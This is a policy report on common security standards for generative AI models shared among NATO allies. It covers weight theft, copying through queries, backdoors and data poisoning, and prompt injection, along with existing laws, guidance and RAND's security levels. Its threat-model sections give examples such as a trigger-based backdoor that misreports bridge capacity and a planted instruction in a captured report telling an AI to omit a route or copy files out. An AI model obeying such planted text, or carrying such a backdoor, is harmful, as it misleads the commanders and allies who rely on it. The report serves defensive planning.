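# Common security standards for allied militaries' generative AI models, and shared defences against theft and tampering

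## What allied militaries have to protect, and from what

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, code, images or sound on request. Armed forces use them to summarise intelligence, draft plans and search software for weaknesses. Allies increasingly rely on the same models. For example, a company in one country builds a model, a second country runs it on its own computers, and staff officers from several more question it. A common security standard would set out how each party must protect the model from theft and tampering, and how the others can check that it has done so. As of December 2026, NATO, the alliance of 32 North American and European states, appears to have published no standard specific to the security of generative models.

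### What a model consists of

A developer builds a generative model from training data, usually trillions of words of text and code. A training program repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) and adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the predictions improve. The weights stay fixed once training ends, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model on suitable chips without the training data or the developer's consent.

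Such a model is general-purpose, and a military will often want to train it further on subjects such as logistics or its own planning formats. This further training, called fine-tuning, uses a smaller body of data. It either changes all the weights, which produces a second file as large as the first, or leaves them unchanged and produces a small add-on file, often about a hundredth of the size or less. Models can reproduce passages of their training text word for word, so a file produced by fine-tuning on secret documents needs at least as much protection as the documents themselves.

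Ordinary software surrounds the weights. A server program loads them onto the chips, separate filters check requests and answers, and standing instructions set the model's role. In most military uses, the software also searches a store of documents and pastes the relevant ones into the request alongside the user's question. The model processes everything as one stream of tokens and cannot reliably distinguish an officer's instruction from a sentence in a retrieved report.

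Few armed forces could build all this from scratch. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Code, Command, and Conflict*, point to the cost of skilled people, computing and data, and to export controls on advanced chips, which together put a national model out of reach for smaller states. Licensing a company's model is cheaper. The military can obtain the weights and run them itself, which keeps its questions on its own network but means it must guard the file. Or it can send requests to the supplier's computers, and the supplier then guards the file and also handles whatever staff type in.

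### How far NATO already shares models

NATO's main shared system is the Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which buys and runs the alliance's computer systems, completed the purchase on 25 March 2025, six months after it first set out the requirement. According to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), the system includes large language models, which are generative models that work with text, and its uses include targeting and planning. US commands around the world were already using Maven heavily when NATO bought it, as Breaking Defense reported in *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025).

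Maven is a platform that connects command systems and their data. It is not itself a generative model, but NATO can plug different models into it. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, in *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), gives France's Mistral AI and the US company Meta as examples, with more planned. The system reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, and NATO's accreditation board has cleared it for the alliance's classified network. Five months later Forces News, in *Melting the frozen middle*, still described the capability as "initial". It also reported that all 32 nations have access, although the rollout so far covers Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's operations, and not yet the whole organisation. SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* puts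 the number of users above 10,000.

Many different groups also help build the system. Palantir's engineers supply the core software, military staff write their own applications on top of it, and firms from France, Germany, Finland and the United Kingdom have connected their products, according to SIGNAL Media's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026). NATO's innovation accelerator had just picked ten more prototypes for integration from 425 applications.

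Political backing followed on 8 July 2026, when NATO's heads of state and government wrote in *The Ankara Summit Declaration* that they were "developing an interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud and adopting powerful AI models". "Interoperable" describes only the cloud here, although the European Council on Foreign Relations, in *NATO’s digital arsenal*, reads the pledge of interoperability as covering the models too. The leaders did not say how they would secure either. One contributor to the Atlantic Council's *Eleven takeaways from the NATO Summit in Ankara* expects agreement on the cloud and the models to be harder to reach than on other capabilities.

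NATO gets OpenAI's cyber models by the other route, buying access to a service. On 17 November 2026 OpenAI announced that NATO would use its Daybreak programme to review software, investigate suspicious activity and test fixes, according to The Straits Times' *Defence alliance NATO partners with OpenAI on cybersecurity*. Help Net Security's *NATO’s AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* gives the volume as up to 300 billion tokens a month, counting both requests and answers. That is consistent with Computertrends' *NATO hledá rychlejší cestu od cloudu k rozhodování*, in which NCIA's general manager, Dylan Browne, puts cyber work with a single provider at more than 10 billion tokens a day. Token counts are a poor guide to how much depends on a model, since software agents may feed the same code through it many times, but this volume is well beyond a trial. National agencies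 in France, Germany and Poland also have Daybreak access, as does Ukraine's digital ministry.

For more sensitive work, such as intelligence and logistics, NATO runs smaller models on its own premises, Browne said, and current policy allows commercial clouds to handle NATO Restricted material, the grade just above unclassified, but not Secret. TecnoAndroid's *NATO, un’infrastruttura segreta nel cloud isolato di Google* describes an option between the two, a Google cloud with its own AI chips and no internet connection, which NATO chose for its Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre.

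### One model, three nations

In a simplified case, a company in Nation A, the supplier nation, trains a model with one trillion weights. Each weight is stored in one byte (8 bits), so the file is one terabyte. It would fit on a portable drive, and a thief could transfer it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours.

Nation B, the host nation, receives the file and runs it in a military data centre. It fine-tunes the model for planning, using its own past operation orders, and connects it to a store of reports from all three countries. Nation C has no copy of the file. Its staff log in from their own headquarters and ask, for example, which bridges along a route can carry a 60-tonne tank.

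With Maven, NATO itself fills B's role. The programme's director, Colonel Arnel David, says the data and servers are NATO's own and are in NATO data centres (quoted in Rozouvan, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, 2026).

### Four kinds of compromise

An enemy can harm this arrangement by obtaining something it should not have, which breaches secrecy, or by changing the model, its data or its software without authority, which breaches integrity.

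**Theft of the weights** breaks secrecy. The thief can run the model without limit on chips that no ally controls, and the allies cannot switch that copy off. The thief can train it further to remove its refusals. The thief can also privately test thousands of inputs until one reliably produces a bad answer, then use that input against the allies' own copy. B's fine-tuned version is more useful to an enemy than A's original, because it carries traces of B's operation orders and shows what sort of plans the allies' staff are likely to receive. B may not notice the theft, because its own copy keeps working as before.

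**Copying through queries**, or model extraction, also breaks secrecy, but without a break-in at the data centre. An enemy who controls one user's account sends many questions, collects the answers and trains another model on them. Any single question can look like a staff officer's ordinary work. The imitation is usually weaker than the original on subjects the questions did not cover, but it may be enough for an enemy who mainly wants to know how allied planners would move a brigade.

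**Tampering before delivery** breaks a model's integrity, even if no secret leaks. An enemy might plant material in the training data so that the finished model misbehaves (data poisoning), edit the weights directly, or alter the software that ships with them. Defenders worry most about backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. B's model might give sound answers in every acceptance test, yet overstate how much weight the bridges over one particular river can bear whenever a request names that river.

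In the three-nation case, A delivers a model to B, and B delivers a modified version to C. If A signs its original file, C cannot use that signature to check what B added afterwards.

**Manipulation in use** can damage the integrity of a model's output without changing any files, so checks on the weights would still pass. In prompt injection, an enemy places text in a document or message that the model wrongly obeys as an instruction. A captured logistics report might contain an instruction for any AI system reading it to leave the northern route out of its answer. Where the model can also search files or send messages, a planted instruction to copy other reports to a place the enemy can read can break secrecy too.

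| Compromise | Entry through nation A | Entry through nation B | Entry through nation C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | The developer's computers, or the transfer to B | Servers and backups, which also hold the fine-tuned version | None, as C has no copy |
| Copying through queries | Other customers of the same base model | Accounts of B's staff | Accounts of C's staff |
| Tampering before delivery | Training data, the weights file, bundled software | Fine-tuning data, the stored file, server software | Software that C's staff use to reach the model |
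| Manipulation in use | Reports that A adds to the document store | Reports that B adds, and the search software | Reports that C adds, and files its staff attach to a question |

C's column matters to anyone writing a standard. A country that only uses the model cannot lose the weights, but it can allow two of the other compromises even if A and B make no mistakes, and it can pass on corrupted answers through its own software.

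The harm a wrong answer does depends on how staff use it and how quickly they act on it. SIGNAL Media cites reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. At that pace, people have little time to catch an error that looks plausible.

### Why a coalition is harder to protect

Each additional holder of a model's weights gives attackers another place to steal them from. Suppose, for illustration, that ten nations each hold a copy and each has an independent 1% chance of losing it in a given year. The chance that at least one copy is stolen is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If one of the ten is careless and has a 20% chance instead, the total rises to 1 − 0.99⁹ × 0.80, or about 27%. Eliminating the risk at the other nine would lower the total only to 20%, while halving the careless nation's risk would lower it to about 18%. An enemy needs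 only one copy, so security spending does the most good at the weakest holder, which is often not the country with the money. RAND, a US research institute, grades holders on a five-level scale by the attackers they can withstand.

A single shared host, such as NATO's own data centres, avoids most of that arithmetic, but it also puts every ally's documents and questions in one place. The Atlantic Council's *Fusion on paper or in practice?* reports that allies share intelligence data selectively and that the data is fragmented across national systems. A country that gives intelligence to NATO can set conditions on who receives it and how they use it. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, Task Force Maven's AI chief, told SIGNAL Media that Maven can enforce such conditions in software, for example by keeping an image tagged "not for targeting" out of all targeting work. SIGNAL Media also reports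 that language models working over large pools of data put national control at risk without such safeguards.

Tags that restrict access to documents do not carry over to models fine-tuned on them. If B trains its model on a report that C has closed to A, traces of the content pass into the weights, which the report's tag does not cover. Secrecy between allies also makes attacks harder to detect. A may refuse to show B its training data, which would prevent B from checking it for poisoned examples. To spot someone copying the model through queries, A would want B's logs of what users asked, but those logs would reveal what C's staff are planning.

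The other difficulty is that a flaw in a shared model reaches everyone who uses it. Within the US forces alone, Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data, according to the Pentagon AI chief cited in Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). An enemy who corrupted one of the old systems would have misled only its users. It is hard to judge from outside how far the US and NATO versions of Maven share code or models, because details of the capability remain largely undisclosed, as SIGNAL Media notes. Sharing also helps with defence, because NATO controls all updates to its version and one repair can reach every user.

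Using more than one model would limit the damage. Browne said he would like to add a second model to NATO's cyber work, to compare results and expose gaps. This would help most against a backdoor in one supplier's file, and less if both developers had trained on the same poisoned web pages. Allies may adopt a wider mix of models for political reasons anyway. The Dutch House of Representatives has called for an alternative to Palantir within two years, France has tested its own command system, Arcadia, in a NATO exercise, and allies dispute who should have access to US models. A mix of models would share fewer flaws, but allies would have to check each one separately before trusting it.

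## What existing security documents already require

An allied standard can build on several existing documents. Government cyber agencies have published joint guidance on securing AI, the US Congress has ordered the Pentagon to write security rules for the AI it buys, and civil standards bodies have drawn up requirements for industry. These differ in legal force: a law binds those it names, a standard usually binds a company only once a contract or law cites it, and joint guidance does not bind anyone, including the governments that signed it. None of these documents covers a model that one ally supplies, another runs and a third uses.

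### Eight nations' advice on AI supply chains

The most widely agreed text is *Artificial intelligence and machine learning: Supply chain risks and mitigations*, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) first published on 16 October 2025. The Centre revised it with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and released the new version on 5 March 2026. This version (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026) adds sections on quarantining data, testing a model's performance and revising risk management. Only three of the eight countries belong to NATO, and none is in the European Union. The text is advice, so each organisation decides which measures to adopt.

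The agencies divide an AI system into five components: data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services such as cloud hosting. They label most data and model risks with codes from a taxonomy of attacks kept by NIST, the US standards institute. Codes starting with .01 cover attacks that stop a system working properly, .02 attacks that corrupt its output, .03 attacks that extract information, and .05 attacks through suppliers. If two allies use these codes in their incident reports, they can tell when they are describing the same type of attack.

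| Risk | NIST codes | Measures that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | .012, .013, .021, .023, .024 | Quarantine, trusted sources, filtering |
| Exposure of training data | .031 to .034, .037, .038 | Removing sensitive details, synthetic data |
| Malicious code in a saved model file | Part of .05 | Safe file formats, scanning |
| Unauthorised changes to a model | .011, .026, .051 | Integrity checks, version registry, performance tests |
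| Malware hidden in the weights | Part of .05 | Scanning, compressing or pruning the model |
| Inputs designed to evade a model | .022, .025 | Monitoring, training on hostile examples |

Data from outside goes first to an isolated quarantine system, where automated tools scan it for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks. Staff move it to internal systems only after it passes. If nation B, the host, wanted to fine-tune its model on nation C's old operation orders, it would first load them on a machine with no connection to the model or the planning network. Scanners are good at finding malware but much worse at finding poisoned data, because a poisoned example can be an ordinary sentence that happens to be false. The agencies accept that poisoning is hard to detect in large datasets, especially when someone has compromised the data at its source, and they prioritise prevention over detection.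 They also warn that a hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file) shows only that the data matches what the source published, not whether someone changed it before publication.

The agencies advise organisations to require and maintain an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), along with a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the components of ordinary software. They expect an AIBOM to name the sources of training data and the model's known limitations, but they prescribe no format. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* notes that the guidance's further reading points to one published format, CycloneDX's machine learning bill of materials. An allied standard would have to specify a format and its compulsory fields. Otherwise, one nation might list every dataset while another lists only its suppliers, and a third could not trace a poisoned source through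 both lists. An AIBOM can also be sensitive, because a dataset's name may reveal what intelligence a country holds.

Safe file formats would be the easiest measure to make mandatory. Some common model file formats can contain code that runs when the file is loaded, so B could infect its own data centre by opening A's delivery. The agencies recommend formats that cannot execute code, or loading options that read only the weights, and they see few significant drawbacks. They cite 2025 research in which malicious model files kept appearing on popular sharing platforms, undetected by security checks. In a 2024 case, attackers compromised a published AI library, and people who installed it also installed software that mined cryptocurrency. The agencies recommend safe formats "where possible", but a military standard could require them without exception for new deliveries. A safe format does not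 protect against a backdoor in the weights.

For models already in use, the agencies recommend that an organisation keep a registry of the versions it has verified, tested and approved, and run new tests before each update. B's fine-tuned model would need a separate entry from A's original. For higher-risk uses, the agencies suggest comparing several models on the same problem, much as NCIA's general manager has proposed for NATO's cyber work. They also recommend that supplier contracts include audit rights, limits on training with the customer's data, and a division of responsibilities.

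For allied purposes, the guidance's main weakness is that it deals mostly with what enters an organisation. It does not list theft of the weights as a risk, and it barely covers copying a model through queries. It includes NIST's code for model extraction (.031), but the text beside the code covers only the exposure of training data. The agencies discuss prompt injection in a few sentences and refer readers elsewhere for advice specific to language models and agents. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, joined separate allied guidance on agents on 30 April 2026 (NSA, 2026).

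### What Congress ordered the Pentagon to write

Theft gets much more attention in the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1512 concerns the Pentagon's own use of AI, and section 1513 the AI it buys.

In section 1512, Congress gave the Pentagon 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), a copy from a database of AI laws, names the threats that the policy must address:

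- malicious code in saved model files
- tampering with models
- data leakage
- prompt injection
- model extraction
- jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions
- attacks through the supply chain

The policy must also cover testing, auditing, monitoring and staff training. Congress separately required a report by 31 August 2026 on how well current practices work, where the gaps are, what risks come from unauthorised AI software, and what extra powers or money the Pentagon needs. The act specifies which subjects the policy must cover but leaves almost all of its technical content to the Pentagon.

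Section 1513 requires a framework of cyber and physical security standards, which the Pentagon must then impose on contractors. The framework covers AI systems the Pentagon acquires and "all associated components", including the weights, source code, development data, training methods and the software used to test the systems (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). It applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host these systems, and the Pentagon should fit the requirements to each task. A firm that only stores the weights would therefore face different rules from the firm that trained them.

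It is less clear whether section 1513 covers an ally. If nation A is the United States and B buys a copy directly from an American company, the section does not cover B's data centre. If the Pentagon buys the model and lets B host it under an agreement, B might count as a covered entity, because the definition includes parties to a "contract or other agreement". But the rest of the section deals with procurement rules for contractors, so it would be risky to base an allied standard on that reading.

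Protection must be proportional to the harm that stealing or tampering with the technology would do to national security or foreign policy. This principle is sensible, but theft and tampering can call for different levels of protection. If anyone can freely download a model's weights, theft does the allies no harm, but tampering could be disastrous once staff use the model to plan a river crossing. B's fine-tuned version needs strong protection against both. A standard with a single combined score would either waste money guarding public weights against theft or leave them under-protected against tampering. Separate scores for theft and tampering would avoid both problems.

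The strictest requirements must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", the US legal category for computer systems that handle intelligence, command of forces, weapons or classified information. Congress told the Pentagon to give priority to the most capable AI systems, because the most serious attackers are likely to want them most, but it did not define "most capable". The category of national security systems does not exist in other countries' law, so allies would need to agree which of their national rules for secret networks give equivalent protection.

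Congress also directed the Pentagon to weigh each requirement's security benefit against how much it would slow AI development, and to build on existing frameworks as far as it can. The act sets no deadline for the framework itself. The only fixed date was for a status update, also due by 16 June 2026.

The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the act's ban on Pentagon use of AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with case-by-case waivers. If an ally fine-tuned a Chinese model and added it to a shared system, US staff might be unable to use it, which is another reason for an AIBOM to record the base model. Another section of the act requires the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states.

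### What the Pentagon has delivered so far

Both deadlines have passed without a public policy or report. In mid-2026 the Washington Examiner column *Binders won't stop bullets* noted that the date for the section 1513 update had passed, but left open whether Congress had received it. Another Examiner column, *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, described the section 1512 report as still owed three weeks before it was due. The Department of War's *Library*, the public document list of the Pentagon's chief information officer, contained no section 1512 policy in July 2026. The Pentagon may still have met its obligations privately, because some of the officer's memos are open only to staff with an access card, and reports to the armed services committees need not be public. Either way, allies without access to those channels have no text to cite.

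The US Department of Defense's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) explains how to fit AI into the department's existing process for approving computer systems. The second version is dated 14 July 2025. Staff first assess the model using a software bill of materials (SBOM), integrity checks, code review and test results. They then add this evidence to the security file of the computers that will run it, and the official responsible for those computers decides whether to approve the whole system.

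An alliance could borrow that procedure. A would send its evidence with the model, and B would still decide whether its own data centre was fit to run it. But the guide is a weak basis for a common minimum because it lets each Pentagon organisation choose its own controls and tolerance for risk. It also does not apply to systems already in operation, although organisations should use it when they upgrade them.

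The guide's security requirements are now mandatory for one group of AI tools. A Pentagon instruction on software took effect on 8 September 2026, and MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that teams writing proprietary software may use only AI tools that were developed to those requirements and have formal approval. The teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*, the same instruction requires SBOMs for both custom and commercial software, and a check of outside components for foreign influence. The record of models and datasets is close to an AIBOM, but it covers tools used to generate or test software, and the instruction does not require the same record for a model that helps staff plan an operation.

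The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, may lead to more such documents. It required defence and intelligence leaders to write baseline AI security practices and standard testing methods within 120 days, a deadline that passed on 3 October. White House officials were to review both before publication, and some of the testing methods may be classified.

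The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Any ally would want the same guarantee. A security fix to a shared model could then have to wait for several governments to approve it, so an allied standard would need a fast procedure for approving urgent fixes.

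A US Senate bill, S. 5601, would also place new reporting duties on large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). They would have to disclose how they protect their models and weights from theft and tampering, and update that information at least every 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The bill was introduced on 29 September 2026 and is not law.

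### The suspended contractor checks

Congress named one existing programme for section 1513 to build on, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). *CMMC for AI*, by the lawyer Matthew Ferraro, called the new section 1513 framework "an important first". CMMC tests whether contractors protect sensitive but unclassified government information. In Phase I, contractors assess themselves. Phase II would have brought in outside assessors from 10 November 2026, the date given in the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026).

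On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended Phase II of the CMMC programme. The War Department (2026) blamed the cost to small businesses and a shortage of assessors, and gave a task force 60 days to review the whole programme. A companion memo told officials to remove outside assessments (Level 2) and government assessments (Level 3) from new solicitations, and from existing contracts at the next opportunity (Byte Back, 2026). Contractors keep their underlying security duties. In the meantime the Pentagon relies on self-assessments and government-led evaluations against NIST SP 800-171, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026).

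Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the task force had set out short- and medium-term steps by late October. The pause was still in place on 18 November, when small contractors testified to Congress. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that the head of a five-person company said it had received a quote of just under $200,000 to prepare for and pass a Level 2 assessment.

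The Pentagon's duty under section 1513 still applies despite the suspension. Congress wanted the framework to extend existing programmes "to the maximum extent feasible", and the Pentagon can write requirements into its procurement rules without CMMC. But it has lost, at least for now, a ready-made way of having someone other than the supplier check compliance. Level 3, where government staff carried out the assessment, would have been the obvious level for the top tier of AI security.

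Even a full CMMC would have needed additions to cover AI models. SP 800-171 protects the confidentiality of government information held by contractors, but a commercial model's weights usually exist before any defence contract and may not count as government information. The publication also deals much less with unauthorised changes to a model than with leaks.

The case for the suspension is also weak for leading AI developers. A $200,000 assessment bill can bankrupt a five-person firm, but it is trivial for a company that spends billions on training models. There are few such companies, so a shortage of assessors matters less too. The Pentagon could exempt small manufacturers and still require outside checks of anyone who holds the weights of its most capable models. SC Media reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, has said the programme should become more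 dynamic and depend less on checks at a single point in time. That would suit models, which change with every update. Until such a scheme exists, an ally that buys an American model has to take the supplier's word for most of this, unless it negotiates the right to inspect.

### Civil and European documents

Civil standards fill some of the gaps, though none was designed for classified military use. In May 2025, agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand issued joint guidance on AI data security. The guidance, which is voluntary like the eight-nation text, covers poisoned data, data from untrustworthy suppliers, and drift, where live data gradually stops resembling the training data. Its advice includes recording where data came from, encrypting it, controlling access according to its sensitivity, and signing it with methods designed to resist quantum computers.

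EN 304 223 is more demanding. ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and digital technology, finalised it in December 2025, building on a British code of practice. Its 13 principles cover a system from design to disposal, and many of its clauses are mandatory for anyone who claims to comply. Developers must publish hashes of the model components they pass to others. Developers who give outsiders access through a software interface must protect the model from attacks through it, for example by limiting how fast a user can send questions. An allied contract could cite the standard now, and an assessor could test a supplier against it more easily than against the other documents here. But it sets a baseline for ordinary industry, with no higher level for a model that a foreign intelligence service is trying to steal. Terms like "appropriate controls" would also need precise definitions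 before two national assessors could be expected to agree.

NIST is developing control overlays for AI, which select and adapt measures from SP 800-53, its main catalogue of security controls. A concept paper in August 2025 proposed separate overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. NIST released the first draft material, on predictive AI, in January 2026. The Pentagon already applies SP 800-53 to its own systems, so it could use a finished overlay for generative models in its approval process with few changes. Allies that use other catalogues would need a table matching the overlay's controls to their own. The draft overlays are a useful source of wording, but they are too unsettled to cite in a contract.

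ISO/IEC 27090, from the two main international standards bodies, gives guidance on threats to AI systems throughout their life cycle. It was still in draft in 2025, so anyone citing it should check which edition is current. A supplier could not be certified against it alone, because it offers guidance and not requirements.

The European Defence Agency's May 2025 white paper on trustworthy AI in defence addresses military use more directly. It discusses how member states could define, test and verify such systems. The paper is not binding, and its use as a NATO text is limited because the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Türkiye are not members of the agency. NATO's own certification effort is at an earlier stage than the finished civil standards.

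European law will not settle the matter either. The EU's AI Act exempts systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because the exemption depends on use, a company that also sells the same general-purpose model to civilian customers must still meet the Act's civilian requirements. For the most powerful models, these include adequate cybersecurity for the model and the computers that hold it. Allies would benefit from that protection at the developer's end, but it does not extend to B's military data centre or the version B has fine-tuned there.

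### What a coalition would have to add

These documents largely leave out four military conditions. The first is the capture of equipment. Most of their measures assume that the owner keeps control of the computers, but a headquarters near the front can lose a server with a working model on it. An allied standard would need to specify which models may be sent forward, how their storage is encrypted, where the keys are kept and how staff can erase the server quickly.

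The Pentagon's guide tells staff to consult classification authorities about the risk of combining data, but otherwise leaves classification to existing policy. It does not settle what grade to give weights that B has fine-tuned on secret reports from three countries, or who may later lower that grade. A cautious starting rule would give the weights the highest grade of any document used, and all the documents' release restrictions, until every country that supplied documents agrees to something else.

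Ships and forward units lose their connections, sometimes for weeks. Their models then go unmonitored, and they don't receive security fixes or warnings that a version has been withdrawn. The standard could set a date on which a model's approval lapses if the unit has not made contact, but a commander who lost a planning tool mid-operation would also see that as a failure. A better rule might keep low-risk functions running after that date and switch off only those that influence the use of force.

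What can be released to allies affects all the other requirements. The eight-nation guidance tells buyers to ask suppliers for evidence, but A's test results may be secret. A standard would therefore have to define the minimum evidence that every nation using the model is allowed to see.

The table below lists something as required only if it appears in law or in a mandatory clause of a standard. Sections 1512 and 1513 require the Pentagon to write rules, which are not yet public.

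| Compromise | Required | Only advised | What a military coalition must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | Section 1513: contractor rules that cover weights | Access controls and encryption | Rules for captured equipment, and a shared way to grade weights trained on several nations' secrets |
| Copying through queries | Section 1512: policy on model extraction. EN 304 223: protection of outside access | Monitoring of questions and answers | A way to search for copying across allies' logs without exposing their plans |
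| Tampering before delivery | Sections 1512 and 1513: rules on tampering and suppliers. EN 304 223: published hashes | Quarantine, AIBOMs, safe file formats, version registries | Evidence for each nation's changes that all users may see, and expiry dates for approvals on disconnected systems |
| Manipulation in use | Section 1512: policy on prompt injection | Monitoring, and separate guidance on agents | Responsibility for the documents each ally contributes, and safeguards that work without a connection |

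## Protecting model weights from theft and copying

An allied standard has to specify how well each holder must protect the weights. The usual reference is a scheme that RAND (2024) published after interviewing 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. It sorts attackers into five classes and matches each to a security level, from SL1 to SL5. A data centre at SL3, for example, should withstand a criminal syndicate but might not withstand a foreign intelligence service.

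### RAND's five levels

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls and logs, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, managed encryption keys, security tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Access through a narrow software interface, approval by more than one person, sweeps for hidden devices |
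| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence services | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights in use, integrity tests of staff |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, protection equal to that for top secret intelligence |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a capable state may know of many software flaws unknown to the defender. SL2 does not cover insider threats, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 is therefore the lowest level an alliance could sensibly accept for a model whose theft would matter.

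The choice between SL4 and SL5 depends on how badly an enemy wants the model. RAND estimates that the most capable states can run more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful of operations get top priority. An assistant that formats supply requests is unlikely to be the target of a top-priority operation. A model that finds unknown software flaws might be, and so might one that nation B has fine-tuned on several allies' war plans.

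RAND lists 38 routes to the weights in nine groups, and attackers have used the vast majority of them against real systems.

| Group | Routes | Example at nation B's data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | An intruder exploits server software that B has not updated |
| Misusing credentials | 4 | A forged message tricks an administrator into revealing a password |
| Undermining access controls | 4 | The login software contains a deliberate weakness |
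| Going around the main defences | 3 | A test machine holds a second, poorly guarded copy |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | An enemy copies the model through queries |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | An enemy picks up signals leaking from the equipment |
| Physical access | 7 | A visitor plants a device, or troops seize the building |
| Supply chain | 3 | An intruder gets in through a maintenance company |
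| People | 5 | An enemy bribes or threatens an engineer |

Strength in one group does not make up for weakness in another. B could have armed guards and excellent encryption and still lose the weights to one bribed administrator. An assessor should grade each group separately and use the lowest grade as the overall grade, since an average would hide the weakness.

RAND did not intend its lists of measures to be a complete standard or a compliance regime. They cover only theft and copying, so allies would need a separate grade for tampering. RAND expected organisations at SL3 to meet CMMC Level 3 in future, but the Pentagon has since dropped those assessments from new contracts.

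The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on the low tens. A coalition would find that limit hard to meet, because if twelve nations hold copies and each gives access to only 20 people, 240 people can reach the model. RAND's partial solution is an interface that lets staff use the weights but not copy them.

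### The draft SL5 standard and what developers claim

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from AI companies, wants developers to be able to achieve it by 2028 or 2029. In March, the group published the first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. It adds to SP 800-53, the NIST catalogue of security controls that the Pentagon already applies, and starts with the measures that take longest to arrange, such as secure buildings and suitable chips.

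The design keeps the weights, and every system that needs direct access to them, in isolated areas called "weight enclaves". Each enclave sits in a single building and runs only software that staff have tested and signed. Hardware limits how much data can leave. Two enclaves may not have a direct network connection, so a host would have to send a large fine-tuned model to another ally on encrypted drives.

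Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. Armed forces already run security clearances, which gives them an advantage in vetting staff but not in screening outside data for hostile content. According to the draft, the best available methods for that screening fail against sophisticated attackers.

Developers' public claims are hard to place on RAND's scale. OpenAI says it built its security programme to guard against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states, according to Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026). A buyer can learn from this which attackers OpenAI has in mind, but not how strong an attack it could withstand. In May 2025 Anthropic said that its stricter protections for a new model, Claude Opus 4, were aimed at sophisticated attackers other than states,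 which is roughly SL3. The Task Force's target date suggests that no developer is at SL5 today. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, RAND's lead author, Nevo, calls for a US national effort to reach that level.

A military host such as B may guard its copy of the model better than the developer does. Secret military systems normally have guards, cleared staff and isolated networks, whereas a company that sells a model to the public has to run it on computers connected to the internet. An enemy who wants the base model can therefore attack the company instead of B. B's extra protection matters most for the fine-tuned version, which exists nowhere else, so a standard should base B's required security level on that version.

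### What is known about thefts

The International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light since. But RAND counts one clear case, and arguably a second, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. In 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online after Meta had shared it with approved researchers. In early 2024 a Mistral model appeared online, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both models seem to have leaked through people who had received the weights legitimately, as every ally that hosts a model does.

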